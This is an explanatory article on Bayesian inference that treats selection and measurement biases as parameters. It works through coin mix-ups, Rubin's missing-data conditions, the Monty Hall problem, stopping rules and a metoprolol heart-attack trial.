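# Modelling how data were collected when updating beliefs: selection and measurement biases as parameters in Bayesian inference

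## Why the meaning of data depends on how they were collected

In Bayesian inference, we express beliefs about an unknown quantity as probabilities and update them by a fixed rule as data arrive. The simplest applications treat the data as a direct reading of that quantity, but the data usually also depend on how they were collected. Some people do not answer surveys, tests miss some cases, patients drop out of trials, and journals publish some results and not others. The collection process includes everything that determines which cases enter the data, how they are measured and what reaches the reader. Statisticians can include this process in the inference as a further unknown with its own probabilities.

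Suppose two clinics each report 30 positive results in 100 tests for an infection. The first clinic tested every patient, while the second tested only patients with a fever. A reader who wants to know how common the infection is among all patients should draw different conclusions from the two reports. A reader who does not know which clinic sent the report has to allow for both ways of selecting patients.

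### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The quantity that the learner wants to know is the parameter of interest, written θ. It might be the share of a population with a disease, or the chance that a coin lands heads. The prior, p(θ), is the probability distribution over the possible values of θ before the learner takes the data x into account, and the posterior, p(θ | x), is the distribution afterwards. The likelihood, p(x | θ), connects them. It is the probability of the data that actually turned up, worked out for each candidate value of θ in turn. Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood:

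p(θ | x) ∝ p(θ) × p(x | θ)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to": dividing by the total over all values of θ makes the posterior add up to one.

For x heads in n tosses of a coin, the likelihood is proportional to θ^x (1 − θ)^(n−x). The introductory tutorial *Bayesian inference* (Loredo and Wolpert, 2024) gives the example of 13 successes in 20 trials. The likelihood peaks at θ = 0.65, where it is about two and a half times as high as at θ = 0.5. That ratio compares how probable the data are under each value, but the odds between the values themselves also depend on the prior. For a coin taken from a cash register, the prior would be concentrated near 0.5, and 20 tosses would barely change it.

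Another necessary tool is averaging over an unknown that matters for the calculation but is of no interest in itself. Loredo and Wolpert introduce it with a die. The probability that the upper face shows a prime number can be found by scoring each face 1 if its number is prime and 0 if not, then adding up the scores weighted by the probability of each face. For a fair die the result is one half. The statistician Joseph Blitzstein, whom they quote, would have named this rule "wishful thinking", because the reasoner asks what it would help to know, calculates as if that were known, and then averages over the possibilities. When the unknown can take a continuous range of values, the sum becomes an integral, and statisticians call this integrating the unknown out.

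### Adding the collection process

Ordinary updating uses p(x | θ), which omits the collection process. The fuller model uses p(x | θ, φ), where the bias parameter φ is an unknown quantity that describes how the collection process distorts what the learner observes. It might be the rate at which a test misses true cases, or the difference between people who answer a survey and people who do not. Greenland (2009), in *Relaxation Penalties and Priors for Plausible Modeling of Nonidentified Bias Sources*, defines a bias parameter as whatever determines the gap between the target and the quantity that analysts commonly estimate in its place.

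Since φ is unknown, it needs a prior, p(φ). There may also be separate data y that bear on φ alone, such as a laboratory's record of how its test performed on samples of known status. If the learner's initial beliefs about θ and φ are independent, and y depends only on φ, the posterior for θ is

p(θ | x, y) ∝ p(θ) ∫ p(x | θ, φ) p(y | φ) p(φ) dφ

The calculation updates prior beliefs about the bias with y, finds the likelihood of the main data under each possible bias, and averages these likelihoods, weighted by the updated beliefs. In many problems, the likelihood depends on θ and φ only through a single combination of them, the effective parameter θ′. The data give direct information about θ′, which might be the share of positive tests among survey respondents rather than the share of the population with the disease.

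An analyst who leaves φ out of the model still makes an assumption about it. Greenland points out that the conventional analysis amounts to a prior that puts all its probability on one point, usually zero bias. In his example, a survey asks people whether they have had some exposure and reports the share who answer yes as the share exposed. This is right only if self-reports match the truth, which no informed observer believes. *A Pragmatic Framework for Bayesian Utility Magnitude-Based Decisions* (2025) notes that a standard posterior covers only sampling uncertainty under the chosen model, unless the analyst adds bias parameters with suitable priors.

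### Two coins and a three-year-old

*A Decision-Analytic Model for Using Scientific Data* (Lehmann, 1989) illustrates the whole method with a small example. A gambler owns two coins that look alike but may have different chances of landing heads, θ1 and θ2, and wants to take the better one to a gambling event. An assistant hands over the coins alternately, naming each one, and the gambler tosses each coin 100 times, which produces two lists of results. If list 1 shows 60 heads and list 2 shows 50, coin 1 looks like the better choice.

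Then it emerges that the assistant is three years old. Some tosses on list 1 may belong to coin 2, and the other way round. Let φ be the chance that a toss on either list came from the wrong coin. The chance of heads on each list is then a mixture:

θ1′ = (1 − φ)θ1 + φθ2

θ2′ = (1 − φ)θ2 + φθ1

If the mix-ups happen independently from toss to toss, the likelihood keeps its familiar form, with the effective parameter where the coin's own chance used to be. For list 1 it is proportional to θ1′^60 (1 − θ1′)^40. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

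θ1′ − θ2′ = (1 − 2φ)(θ1 − θ2)

so mix-ups shrink the visible difference by a factor of 1 − 2φ and leave the sum of the two chances alone. For any assumed φ below one half, the gambler can undo the shrinkage and find the pair of chances that fits the lists best.

| Mix-up rate φ | Best fit, coin 1 | Best fit, coin 2 | Difference | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.070 |
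| 0.1 | 0.613 | 0.488 | 0.125 | 0.088 |
| 0.2 | 0.633 | 0.467 | 0.167 | 0.117 |
| 0.4 | 0.800 | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.350 |
| 0.5 | any pair averaging 0.55 | any pair averaging 0.55 | undetermined | undetermined |

At φ = 0.2 the best-fitting chances are about 0.633 and 0.467, so the mix-ups had hidden two fifths of the difference between the coins. Correcting for them does not strengthen the evidence, because the standard error, which measures how far chance alone typically throws an estimate off, grows by the same factor as the difference. With flat priors on both coins, the probability that coin 1 is better is about 0.92 whether φ is 0 or 0.2. At φ = 0.5 each list is an even mix of results from the two coins, so neither list carries any information about which coin is better.

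So far φ has been known. Now suppose the gambler considers two explanations. Either the child errs one time in five (φ = 0.2), or the child has learned the names the wrong way round and errs four times in five (φ = 0.8). The gambler gives the first explanation a probability of 0.75 and the second 0.25. Coin 1 is better with probability 0.92 under the first explanation and 0.08 under the second. The lists cannot change the gambler's probabilities for the two explanations, because swapping the coins and swapping the names produce exactly the same results. The overall probability that coin 1 is better is therefore 0.75 × 0.92 + 0.25 × 0.08, or about 0.71. Coin 1 is still the right choice, but the gambler is much less confident in it. Lehmann also suggests asking what prior over the mix-ups would change the decision. Here it would change only if the gambler thought it more likely than not that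 the child had swapped the names.

Even a million more tosses could not raise the probability that coin 1 is better above 0.75, because they would not reduce the doubt about the names. A little data of the other kind, y, can raise it further. Suppose the gambler marks coin 1 with paint and watches five hand-overs, and the child names the coin correctly in four of them. That result is 64 times as probable if φ = 0.2 as if φ = 0.8. The odds in favour of the first explanation rise from 3 to 1 to 192 to 1, and the probability that coin 1 is better returns to about 0.92.

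Lehmann's own formula allows the two coins to have different mix-up rates. φ1 is the proportion of the time that the child hands over coin 1 but calls it coin 2, and φ2 is the proportion of the time that the child hands over coin 2 but calls it coin 1. He writes the chance of heads in list 1 as θ1′ = (1 − φ1)θ1 + φ2θ2. These weights add up to one only when the rates are equal. If φ1 = 0.1 and φ2 = 0.3, the weights are 0.9 and 0.3, so for two coins that always landed heads the formula would give a chance of 1.2, which is impossible. If the child hands over each coin equally often, dividing both weights by their sum corrects the formula, and the weights become 0.75 and 0.25.

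Lehmann also applies the equal-rate mixture to a trial of metoprolol, a heart drug, in which 19.1 per cent of patients in each group withdrew from their assigned treatment. The death rate in the drug group therefore combines the risk of patients who took the drug with the risk of patients who did not, and the withdrawal rate provides the separate data on φ.

### Why a larger sample does not remove bias

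Selection bias is distortion from how cases enter the data. Measurement bias, which epidemiologists also call information bias, is distortion from how someone records the variables for those cases. Random error is chance variation between samples, which occurs even when selection and measurement are faultless.

Only random error shrinks as the sample grows. Chance deviations fall in both directions and increasingly cancel, so the standard error of an average falls with the square root of the number of cases. A bias shifts the average in the same direction however many cases there are. *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2024), written for the European Food Safety Authority, likewise states that systematic error would remain even in an infinitely large study.

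Suppose the coins' true chances of heads are 0.7 and 0.5, and φ = 0.2. The share of heads on list 1 then approaches 0.66 as the number of tosses grows. If 100 tosses give exactly that share, the usual 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.57 to 0.75, which includes the true 0.7. With the same share after 10,000 tosses, the interval narrows to about 0.65 to 0.67 and excludes 0.7, so the gambler is more confident in a wrong answer. Gustafson and Greenland (2009), in *Interval Estimation for Messy Observational Data*, state the general result that when the quantity an analyst estimates differs from the target, the chance that the interval contains the target tends to zero as the sample grows.

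The same thing happens with confounding, where a third factor influences both a supposed cause and its supposed effect. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (2023) describes a simulation in which an exposure had no effect on an outcome, so the correct relative risk was 1, but a weak common cause raised the probability of both. As the simulated sample grew, the interval narrowed around a higher value, about 1.17 with the chosen probabilities.

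Gustafson and Greenland tested how much difference a bias parameter makes, using simulated surveys of 500 people in which some did not respond. The aim was to estimate the share of everyone, respondents or not, who had some trait. Their bias parameter was the gap between nonrespondents and respondents in the log odds of having the trait, where the odds are the probability of having it divided by the probability of not having it. They drew the gap evenly from −2 to 2, and at either extreme the odds are about seven times as high in one group as in the other. Intervals that assumed no gap were meant to contain the true share 95 per cent of the time, but did so in 42 per cent of surveys. Bayesian intervals with a prior spread evenly over the same range contained it in 95 per cent, but were two and a half times as wide on average (0.28 against 0.11).

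The Bayesian intervals reached 95 per cent largely because the prior exactly matched the spread of biases in the simulation. When the simulation drew the gap from −3 to 3 and the prior stayed at −2 to 2, they contained the true value 80 per cent of the time. This was well below the stated rate, though the intervals that ignored nonresponse contained it only 30 per cent of the time.

### Where the approach came from

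Part of the idea comes from the statistics of missing data. Rubin (1975), in *A Method for Formalizing Subjective Notions About the Effect on Non-Respondents*, showed survey analysts how to turn their beliefs about nonrespondents into an interval for the average answer had everyone responded. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and missing data*, gave the process that causes missing data its own parameter, separate from θ, and asked when an analyst can safely leave that process out of the analysis.

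Medical decision analysts arrived at a similar construction in the 1980s. They had to advise on treatments using studies that differed in design and quality, and discarding every flawed study would have left them with little evidence. Eddy (1989), in *The Confidence Profile Method*, modelled particular biases, including patient selection, errors in measuring outcomes and patients crossing over between the arms of a trial, and derived adjusted likelihood functions from these models. Eddy, Hasselblad and Shachter (1990), in *An Introduction to a Bayesian Method for Meta-analysis*, described the method as also able to account for uncertainty about the biases.

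Lehmann worked in medical informatics at Stanford and borrowed this group's mixture formula for withdrawals, but he addressed his paper to researchers in artificial intelligence. Many of their systems updated beliefs from experience, and he objected that the models usually left implicit how far to trust the method that produced the data. *Bayesian Prediction for Artificial Intelligence* (Self and Cheeseman, 1987), one of the papers on learning he cited, argued that a system should predict by averaging over all the models it considers possible instead of selecting the best one. Lehmann's proposal extends that advice to models of how the data were produced.

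Epidemiologists later developed the approach for studies with several biases at once, notably Greenland (2005) in *Multiple‐bias modelling for analysis of observational data*. He argued that informal judgement often misses how biases interact, particularly when small standard errors make a result look secure. The missing-data version is still used. For example, *Overcoming Selection Bias in Statistical Studies With Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) includes the probability of selection in the likelihood and integrates out the unobserved values.

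## Deciding whether the collection process can be left out

Adding a bias parameter φ complicates the calculation and usually makes the answer less precise, so the analyst should first ask whether the posterior for θ would be the same without it. If so, the collection process is ignorable. Rubin set out the standard conditions for this in 1976. He wrote about missing data, but the idea applies more widely, because an untested patient or an unreported experiment can also be treated as missing data.

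### Rubin's result, step by step

Let y be all the values the analyst wants, and m the pattern of which values are recorded and which are missing. This pattern splits y into a recorded part, y_obs, and an unrecorded part, y_mis. *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) gives a full proof of the result below.

The joint probability of the values and the pattern is a product of two factors. The first describes the world and the second describes the collection process:

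p(y, m | θ, φ) = p(y | θ) × p(m | y, φ)

The analyst does not know y_mis, and so has to integrate it out:

p(y_obs, m | θ, φ) = ∫ p(y_obs, y_mis | θ) p(m | y_obs, y_mis, φ) dy_mis

This is the full likelihood. Both factors contain y_mis, so in general nobody can separate them. But suppose that, for every value of φ, the pattern that occurred is equally probable whatever the unrecorded values are. The second factor is then constant inside the integral and can move outside it:

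p(y_obs, m | θ, φ) = p(m | y_obs, φ) × p(y_obs | θ)

Now θ and φ sit in different factors. If their priors are independent as well, multiplying by p(θ)p(φ) and integrating φ out gives

p(θ | y_obs, m) ∝ p(θ) p(y_obs | θ) × ∫ p(φ) p(m | y_obs, φ) dφ

The last integral does not contain θ, so it drops out as a constant, leaving ordinary updating on the recorded values. The analyst can ignore φ even if the collection process was complicated and nobody knows how it worked.

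The condition on the priors is easy to overlook. Suppose a region's infection rate is equally likely to be 10 or 30 per cent. Officials know the rate, and they test a fifth of the population if it is 10 per cent and three fifths if it is 30 per cent. They choose people by lottery, so who is tested doesn't depend on who is infected. Yet a learner who knows this policy and hears that three fifths of the population took the test can infer that the infection rate is 30 per cent before seeing any results, so the testing rate φ is evidence about the infection rate θ.

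Rubin described his conditions as the weakest general ones under which leaving out the collection process always leads to correct inferences. Little and Zanganeh point out that these conditions are not always necessary. For example, a researcher may want only the infection rates among people with and without a fever. Enrolling people according to whether they have a fever does not distort either rate, even if nobody recorded anything about the people not enrolled, but it would distort the rate in the population as a whole.

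### Three kinds of missing data

Statisticians call the condition on the pattern "missing at random". The name is confusing because the gaps may follow a strict rule, as long as the rule uses only recorded values. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* illustrates this condition, "missing completely at random" and "missing not at random" with a weighing scale that sometimes gives no reading. If the scale is used to weigh ten parcels of 1 kg and ten of 3 kg, the true average is 2 kg.

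Data are missing completely at random if the probability of the pattern of missing values does not depend on any of the values, recorded or unrecorded. For example, the scale's battery might fail at unpredictable moments and lose about half the readings of each weight. This only makes the sample smaller, and the remaining readings still average about 2 kg.

Data are missing at random if the probability of the pattern of gaps depends only on recorded values. Suppose the scale fails half the time on a soft surface and never on a hard one, and a clerk records which surface each parcel stood on. If ten 1 kg parcels stood on the hard surface and ten 3 kg parcels on the soft one, the clerk gets ten readings of 1 kg, five of 3 kg and five gaps. The readings average 1.67 kg, although the parcels average 2 kg. An analyst who includes the surface in the model recovers the 2 kg average, because the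 five missing weights are then estimated from the soft-surface readings, which average 3 kg.

Data are missing not at random if the probability of the pattern of missing values also depends on unrecorded values. Now all the parcels stand on the same surface, and the scale fails half the time on heavy ones. The clerk has the same fifteen readings and five gaps as before, but nothing in the record shows that the gaps are related to weight. To recover the average, the analyst needs a parameter φ that describes how the failures depend on weight, and some outside knowledge about its value.

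The recorded weights are identical in the last two cases. The soft-surface process is ignorable because the clerk recorded the surface and the analyst used it. If the analyst discarded the surface column, the data would change from missing at random to missing not at random.

*On the definition of informative vs. ignorable nuisance process* (2019) finds Rubin's original wording of the definition ambiguous, and Seaman and colleagues show that later authors used the term for two different conditions. The weaker condition concerns only the pattern of recorded and missing values that actually occurred, while the stronger one concerns every pattern that could have occurred. Seaman and colleagues recount a disagreement between two statisticians, Heitjan and Diggle, about a study that could have lost some measurements but lost none. Heitjan held that the data were missing at random, since there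 were no unrecorded values for the pattern to depend on. Diggle disagreed because the chance of recording a measurement depended on its value. Both were right, because Heitjan was using the weaker condition and Diggle the stronger. The derivation above needs only the weaker condition, because a posterior uses only the data actually observed. An analyst who leaves out the process but also wants to know how often Bayesian intervals would contain the truth in repeated studies needs the stronger one.

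### What ignorability does not guarantee

Rubin's result shows when a calculation that models the missing-data process gives the same answer as one that leaves it out. Näf and Chérief-Abdellatif (2026), in *Asymptotics of Nonparametric Estimation under general non-monotone MAR missingness*, stress that this agreement does not make either answer right. If the analyst models the gaps as missing at random, the two calculations agree whatever the real process was, and both are wrong if the data were not missing at random.

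Even when data are missing at random, the posterior may never converge on the truth. The second clinic in the opening example tested only patients with a fever. If its records show who had a fever, testing depended only on a recorded value and the process is ignorable. But the clinic has no test results for patients without a fever, so for them the analyst has only the prior and the model's assumptions about how the two groups resemble each other. To prove that the posterior converges on the true distribution, Näf and Chérief-Abdellatif therefore add a positivity condition, which requires every kind of case to have some minimum chance of having all its values recorded.

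### Monty Hall with an uncertain host

The best-known problem in which the collection process is not ignorable is a game show puzzle. A car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors, and goats are behind the other two. The player picks door 1. The host, Monty Hall, knows where the car is and must open one of the other doors without revealing it. He opens door 3, and the player may switch to door 2.

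The host's choice of door depends on where the car is, so the player can learn more from it than that door 3 hides a goat. Many people ignore this and see no reason to switch, because door 3 is ruled out and the other two doors were equally likely to begin with. Let h be the probability that the host opens door 3 when the car is behind door 1 and he has a free choice.

| Car is behind | Prior | Probability that he opens door 3 | Product |
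|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | 1/3 | h | h/3 |
| Door 2 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Door 3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing the product for door 2 by the total gives the probability that switching wins:

(1/3) / (1/3 + h/3) = 1/(1 + h)

The popular answer of 2/3 assumes h = 1/2, though switching is never worse than staying, whatever the value of h. *Monty Hall problem revisited once more* (2018) also works through the extremes. A host who avoids door 3 whenever he can (h = 0) opens it only when the car is behind door 2, so switching is certain to win. If he opens door 3 whenever he can (h = 1), the player learns only that it hides a goat, and switching wins half the time.

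A player who does not know h can give it a prior. Since h enters the table only as a multiplier, averaging over the prior replaces h with its mean. That mean is 1/2 whether the player is certain that h = 1/2, considers every value equally likely, or is sure that the host always favours one door but has no idea which, so the answer is 2/3 in all three cases.

The three players' answers diverge when the game is repeated. Suppose they watch ten games in which the contestant picked door 1 and the car was behind it, and the host opened door 3 in nine of them. The player with the flat prior now has a mean of 10/12 for h, and calculates that switching wins with probability 0.55 after the host opens door 3 and 0.86 after he opens door 2. The player who was certain that h = 1/2 has learned nothing and still answers 2/3 in both cases.

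The player may also be unsure how the host chose the door. If the host did not know where the car was and opened door 3 at random, he was as likely to reveal a goat with the car behind door 1 as with the car behind door 2, so switching would win half the time. A player who thought, before the door was opened, that this host and the standard one (h = 1/2) were equally likely should put the chance that switching wins at 0.6.

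### When reports overlap

In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern (2003) trace the general mistake to working in what they call the naive space. For the player who strikes out door 3, this is the list of places where the car might be. The correct calculation needs a larger space that pairs each possible state of the world with each thing the learner might be told in that state. Here the larger space has four entries, because the host has a choice only when the car is behind door 1.

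The naive calculation is right when the learner was equally likely to receive the report under every possibility the report leaves open. Statisticians call this condition coarsening at random, because the report is a coarse version of the truth. Missing at random is the special case in which each value is either recorded exactly or not recorded at all.

When the host opens door 3, he is in effect reporting that the car is behind door 1 or door 2. He does this with probability h if the car is behind door 1 and probability 1 if it is behind door 2, so the condition requires h = 1. When he opens door 2, he is reporting that the car is behind door 1 or door 3, and the condition then requires h = 0. Since h can't be both, no rule for choosing doors makes the naive calculation right for both reports.

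The problem arises because the two reports overlap at door 1. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) has a similar example with a die. If the die shows 1 or 2, the learner hears that the result is between 1 and 4. If it shows 5 or 6, the learner hears that it is between 3 and 6. If it shows 3 or 4, the speaker picks either report at random. A learner who hears "between 1 and 4" and only rules out 5 and 6 gives a 3 or 4 a probability of one half. The correct probability is one third, because the speaker would have given the other report half the time if the result were 3 or 4.

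Grünwald and Halpern prove that the condition holds for every possible way of choosing reports only if no two reports overlap. With overlapping reports, it can still hold in special cases. In one case that matters a great deal in practice, a laboratory has several instruments, each of which sorts results into its own set of non-overlapping categories, and someone picks the instrument without regard to the result. The naive calculation is then correct, even though categories from different instruments may overlap.

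The learner cannot tell from the reports alone whether the condition holds, and has to find out how the speaker chooses what to report. Grünwald and Halpern cite a proof by Gill, van der Laan and Robins that the condition is compatible with any frequencies of reports. They add that reconciling the two can require absurd assumptions. A viewer who sees the host open door 2 half the time and door 3 half the time could keep the naive calculation only by assuming that the car is always behind door 1 or never behind it.

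### Selective reporting and stopping rules

Dawid and Dickey (1977) studied the same question for selectively reported data, where someone sees all the results and decides which to pass on. For example, a researcher might toss a coin ten times, then ten times more, and report only that one batch gave eight heads. If we ignore how the batch was chosen, that result is 6.9 times as probable for a coin with a 0.8 chance of heads as for a fair one. This ratio is correct if the researcher always reports the first batch, and the second batch can then be ignored. If the researcher reports whichever batch had more heads, the correct likelihood is the probability that the higher of the two counts is eight. The ratio then falls to 3.4, because the report also implies that the other batch had at most eight heads, which is more probable for a fair coin.

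A stopping rule determines when data collection ends. Suppose a coin has given nine heads and three tails. One experimenter planned 12 tosses, while another planned to stop at the third tail. The tosses they didn't make are the missing data. Each decision to continue depended only on tosses already recorded, so the likelihood is proportional to θ^9 (1 − θ)^3 in both cases. By Rubin's result, the stopping rule is ignorable, and both experimenters should reach the same posterior from the same prior.

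Many statisticians have found this hard to accept, because standard significance tests give different answers for the two plans. The tests calculate the probability that a fair coin would give a result at least as favourable to heads as the one observed, which depends on what other results were possible. This probability is 7.3 per cent under the first plan and 3.3 per cent under the second, so only the second experimenter's result is significant at the usual threshold of 5 per cent.

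A more worrying objection to the Bayesian position is that ignoring the stopping rule seems to reward an experimenter who tosses a fair coin until a conventional test rejects fairness at the 5 per cent level. Given unlimited time, the experimenter is certain to succeed. Bayesians can reply that the likelihood ratio is much harder to manipulate. If the coin is fair, the chance that the ratio in favour of any particular rival value for the probability of heads ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20.

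The reply does not fully settle the matter. As Seaman and colleagues note, Bayesian statisticians often care how their estimates would behave in repeated use, and an interval with good coverage for a fixed sample size may lose that coverage under an aggressive stopping rule. The disagreement is largely about whether inference should depend only on the observed data or also on data that might have been observed.

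Both sides can agree that the stopping rule is not ignorable in two cases. In the first, the experimenter stopped because of something missing from the record, such as a third batch of tosses that went badly. In the second, the choice of rule reflects private knowledge of the coin, so the priors for θ and φ are no longer independent.

### Following up the interesting cases

Ignorability can save a great deal of work when data collection depends on human choices that nobody could model. Astronomical surveys detect far more objects than anyone can study closely, so observers choose which to follow up, often on incomplete information. In *What You Don't Know Won't Hurt You*, Essick and Farah (2026) asked whether an analyst has to model those choices to describe the whole population of objects.

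In a simulated survey, objects had true values that followed a bell curve, and the aim was to recover the curve's mean and spread. The survey gave each detected object a rough reading, and follow-up observations gave some of them a second reading that was ten times as precise. In one simulated catalogue, 500 objects were detected and 56 received follow-up. The chance of follow-up rose with the rough reading, from about 12 per cent at a reading of 3 to 50 per cent at 5 and about 88 per cent at 7, so the 56 objects were a badly biased sample. The posterior centred on the true mean and spread even though the analysis did not model how objects were chosen for follow-up.

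The choice of which objects to follow up depended only on the rough readings, and the analysis kept those readings for all 500 objects, including the 444 that nobody followed up. By Rubin's argument, the probability of follow-up therefore enters the likelihood only as a factor that does not depend on the population, so it cancels in the posterior.

To check that this was not a chance result, Essick and Farah generated 1,000 catalogues and applied seven follow-up strategies to each, including following up nothing, everything, a random half, the 50 objects with the largest readings and the 50 with the smallest. They tested whether the posterior intervals contained the truth as often as they should. Six strategies passed comfortably. The seventh, the 50 smallest readings, gave a p-value of 0.02, but at least one of seven independent tests would give a value that low about one time in eight even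 if all the intervals were correctly calibrated. The prior matched the distribution from which the simulation drew the true values, a favourable condition that real surveys lack.

A harder test involved stars with unseen companions. These made up 7.4 per cent of the simulated population, 21 per cent of the detected candidates and 74 per cent of those selected for follow-up. The analysis estimated their share of the population at 3.9 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.5 to 9.3 per cent. The interval is wide, but it contains the true share and lies far below the percentages among the candidates and the follow-up selection.

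The choice of what to follow up still affects precision. In a simulated measurement of the universe's expansion, following up a different ten of the 50 events changed the posterior's standard deviation by a factor of up to about 1.5.

Several things break the result:

- **Discarding follow-up data because of what they show.** If an observer takes a second reading and drops it because it looks dull, the decision depends on a value that is no longer in the analysis. Dropping it because of the original rough reading does no harm.
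- **Choosing on information that nobody kept.** Observers may use everything learned so far, including earlier follow-ups, but all of it has to go into the analysis.
- **Forgetting the first selection.** An object that the survey missed has no rough reading on record, so detection depends on unrecorded values. The analyst still has to model it with a selection function, the probability that an object with a given value enters the data.
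- **Leaving out contaminants.** If the catalogue contains other kinds of object, the model has to describe them too. Essick and Farah leave open how much a poor description of the contaminants would distort the result.

### Whether people ask the question

Analysts can apply these conditions only if they realize that data may be missing. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) tested whether people account for missing data in a laboratory experiment. Participants estimated an unknown quantity from several numerical signals, but an information source chose which signals to pass on based on whether they agreed with the participant's first impression. A substantial fraction of participants simply averaged the signals they saw.

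In a made-up case, six numbers are each equally likely to be 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150, and the source passes on only those above 100. A participant who receives 110, 130 and 150 and averages them answers 130. But the three absent numbers must each be 50, 70 or 90, which average 70, so the best estimate of the average of all six is 100. Enke's further treatments suggested that many participants did not even think of the absent signals. Averaging only the received signals was more common when the problem required more complex calculation, which suggests that people can reason about selection but often do not try.

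Infants do surprisingly well in a simpler setting. Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2010) ran five experiments with children about 15 months old. In one comparison, an experimenter took three blue balls from a box and squeezed them to make them squeak. The box held mostly blue balls for some infants and mostly yellow for others. Each infant then received a yellow ball. Infants were more likely to try squeezing it if the box held mostly blue balls.

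That reaction is sensible given how the sample arose. If three quarters of the balls are blue, the probability of drawing three blue ones by chance is about 42 per cent, so the draw gives no reason to think that blue balls are special. If only a quarter are blue, the probability is under 2 per cent, so the experimenter probably chose the blue balls on purpose, perhaps because yellow ones do not squeak. When the experimenters made clear whether the draw was random or deliberate, the infants adjusted their expectations accordingly. They could see the box and the hand reaching into it, whereas Enke's participants had to think of signals that never appeared.

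## Tracing the path from the population to the reported figure

When the collection process is not ignorable, the analyst has to describe it. A single φ for everything that might have gone wrong is of little use, because nobody could say which values are plausible. Lehmann, who devised the example of the two coins, divides the path from a population to a published figure into short links. Each link has its own bias, which raises a question that a reader can try to answer, such as how many patients stopped taking a drug.

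### Lehmann's chain

Lehmann imagines a physician who reads about a trial to treat one patient, and he splits the parameter of interest into four. The patient parameter is this patient's risk of, say, dying within three months. The population parameter is the risk among people the physician regards as comparable. The sample parameter is the risk that a perfectly executed study of the trial's participants would measure. The effective sample parameter is the risk under the conditions in which the study actually ran, so it corresponds to θ′. The data then pass through three stages: what happened to the participants, what the investigators recorded, and what they published.

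| From | To | What the physician needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's risk | Population's risk | How the patient compares with the population |
| Population's risk | Sample's risk, as designed | Selection (who entered the study) and protocol design (how investigators assigned treatments) |
| Sample's risk, as designed | Effective risk | Implementation (how far practice departed from the protocol) |
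| Effective risk | True outcomes | A probability model, because chance enters here |
| True outcomes | Recorded data | Measurement reliability |
| Recorded data | Reported data | Credibility of the reporter |

If the physician knows the selection bias, the risk in the sample can be calculated from the risks in the population. Suppose the risk of death is 10 per cent for patients under 65 and 20 per cent for older ones, and the population contains equal numbers of each, so its overall risk is 15 per cent. If a study enrols three younger patients for every older one, the risk in the sample is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 20, or 12.5 per cent. That figure can be wrong only if the population risks or the mix of ages is wrong. The only uncertainty about the link between population and sample is therefore in the bias parameter, which can have its own prior and data, and the same is true of implementation.

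The true outcomes depend on chance as well as on the effective risk. With a risk of 12.5 per cent, we would expect about 25 deaths among 200 patients, but 20 or 30 would not be surprising.

Lehmann also treats the recorded data as fixed once the true outcomes and the reliability of the measurements are known. This is too strong if reliability means only the error rates, because a test that detects 90 per cent of true cases will find 45 out of 50 on average, but sometimes 43 or 47. *A Bayesian Computer-Based Approach to the Physician's Use of the Clinical Research* (Lehmann, 1991) avoids this problem by moving measurement error to the parameters. The true risk and the error rates together then determine the probability that a patient's record shows the outcome, and the records vary by chance.

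Authors often publish only a summary of their data, such as a death rate. Whether the summary leaves out anything important depends on which biases the reader is considering. If everyone took the assigned treatment, total deaths in each group are enough for a simple comparison. If some patients stopped taking it, the reader also wants to know how many of them died.

### A heart-attack trial, link by link

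Lehmann's patient is a 55-year-old woman who has just had a heart attack, and her physician is considering metoprolol. Hjalmarson and colleagues tested the drug in Sweden and published the results in *Effect on mortality of metoprolol in acute myocardial infarction* (1981). For 90 days, patients received either a placebo or metoprolol, given first by injection and then orally. Of the 698 patients assigned to metoprolol, 40 died (5.7 per cent), compared with 62 of the 697 assigned to placebo (8.9 per cent).

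The physician first has to choose a population. Middle-aged women would resemble the patient more closely, but there are more data on middle-aged adults of both sexes, and Lehmann chooses this larger group.

The next step is selection. The trial enrolled anyone with a definite or suspected heart attack on arrival at hospital, although Lehmann describes the sample as heart-attack victims from south Sweden. Of the 1,395 patients, 809 had a definite heart attack, 162 had a probable one, and 424 (30 per cent) fell into neither category. These 424 patients presumably had a lower risk of death, so the trial's death rates may be too low for a woman whose heart attack is certain.

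The protocol design raises fewer worries. The investigators assigned treatments at random, and neither patients nor physicians knew who was receiving the drug. The two groups had similar characteristics at the start, which suggests the randomization worked. Measurement is unlikely to be a serious problem either, because the investigators established whether each patient was alive, including those who had stopped treatment. Lehmann considers the reporters highly credible.

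The remaining link is implementation, because 19.1 per cent of patients in each group withdrew from their assigned treatment.

### Correcting for withdrawals

Let φ be the share of patients who withdrew, θ_drug the death rate on the drug and θ_base the death rate without it. If withdrawn patients have the baseline risk, the effective rate in the metoprolol group is

θ′_drug = (1 − φ)θ_drug + φθ_base

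In the coin example both lists were mixtures. Here only the drug group is, because a patient who stops taking a placebo still has the baseline risk. Using the placebo group's death rate as the baseline and solving for the rate on the drug gives

θ_drug = (0.0573 − 0.191 × 0.0890) / 0.809 ≈ 0.050

The estimated death rate on metoprolol falls from 5.7 to 5.0 per cent, and the drug's advantage over placebo grows from 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points. The standard error grows by the same factor, from 1.4 to 1.7 points, as it did with the coins.

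Withdrawn patients may not have had the baseline risk, as we assumed. Sicker patients may have been more likely to stop. Those who stopped after the first injection had received some of the drug. A patient who died on the first day could not withdraw on the second, so the withdrawn patients exclude some of the earliest deaths. The published totals do not separate deaths among withdrawn patients, but we can see how much the assumption matters by trying other death rates for them. The table assumes that withdrawn patients had the same death rate in both groups.

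| Death rate after withdrawal | Deaths among the 133 who withdrew from metoprolol | Death rate, stayed on metoprolol | Death rate, stayed on placebo | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4% (half the baseline) | 6 | 6.0% | 9.9% | 0.61 |
| 8.9% (the baseline) | 12 | 5.0% | 8.9% | 0.56 |
| 17.8% (twice the baseline) | 24 | 2.9% | 6.8% | 0.42 |
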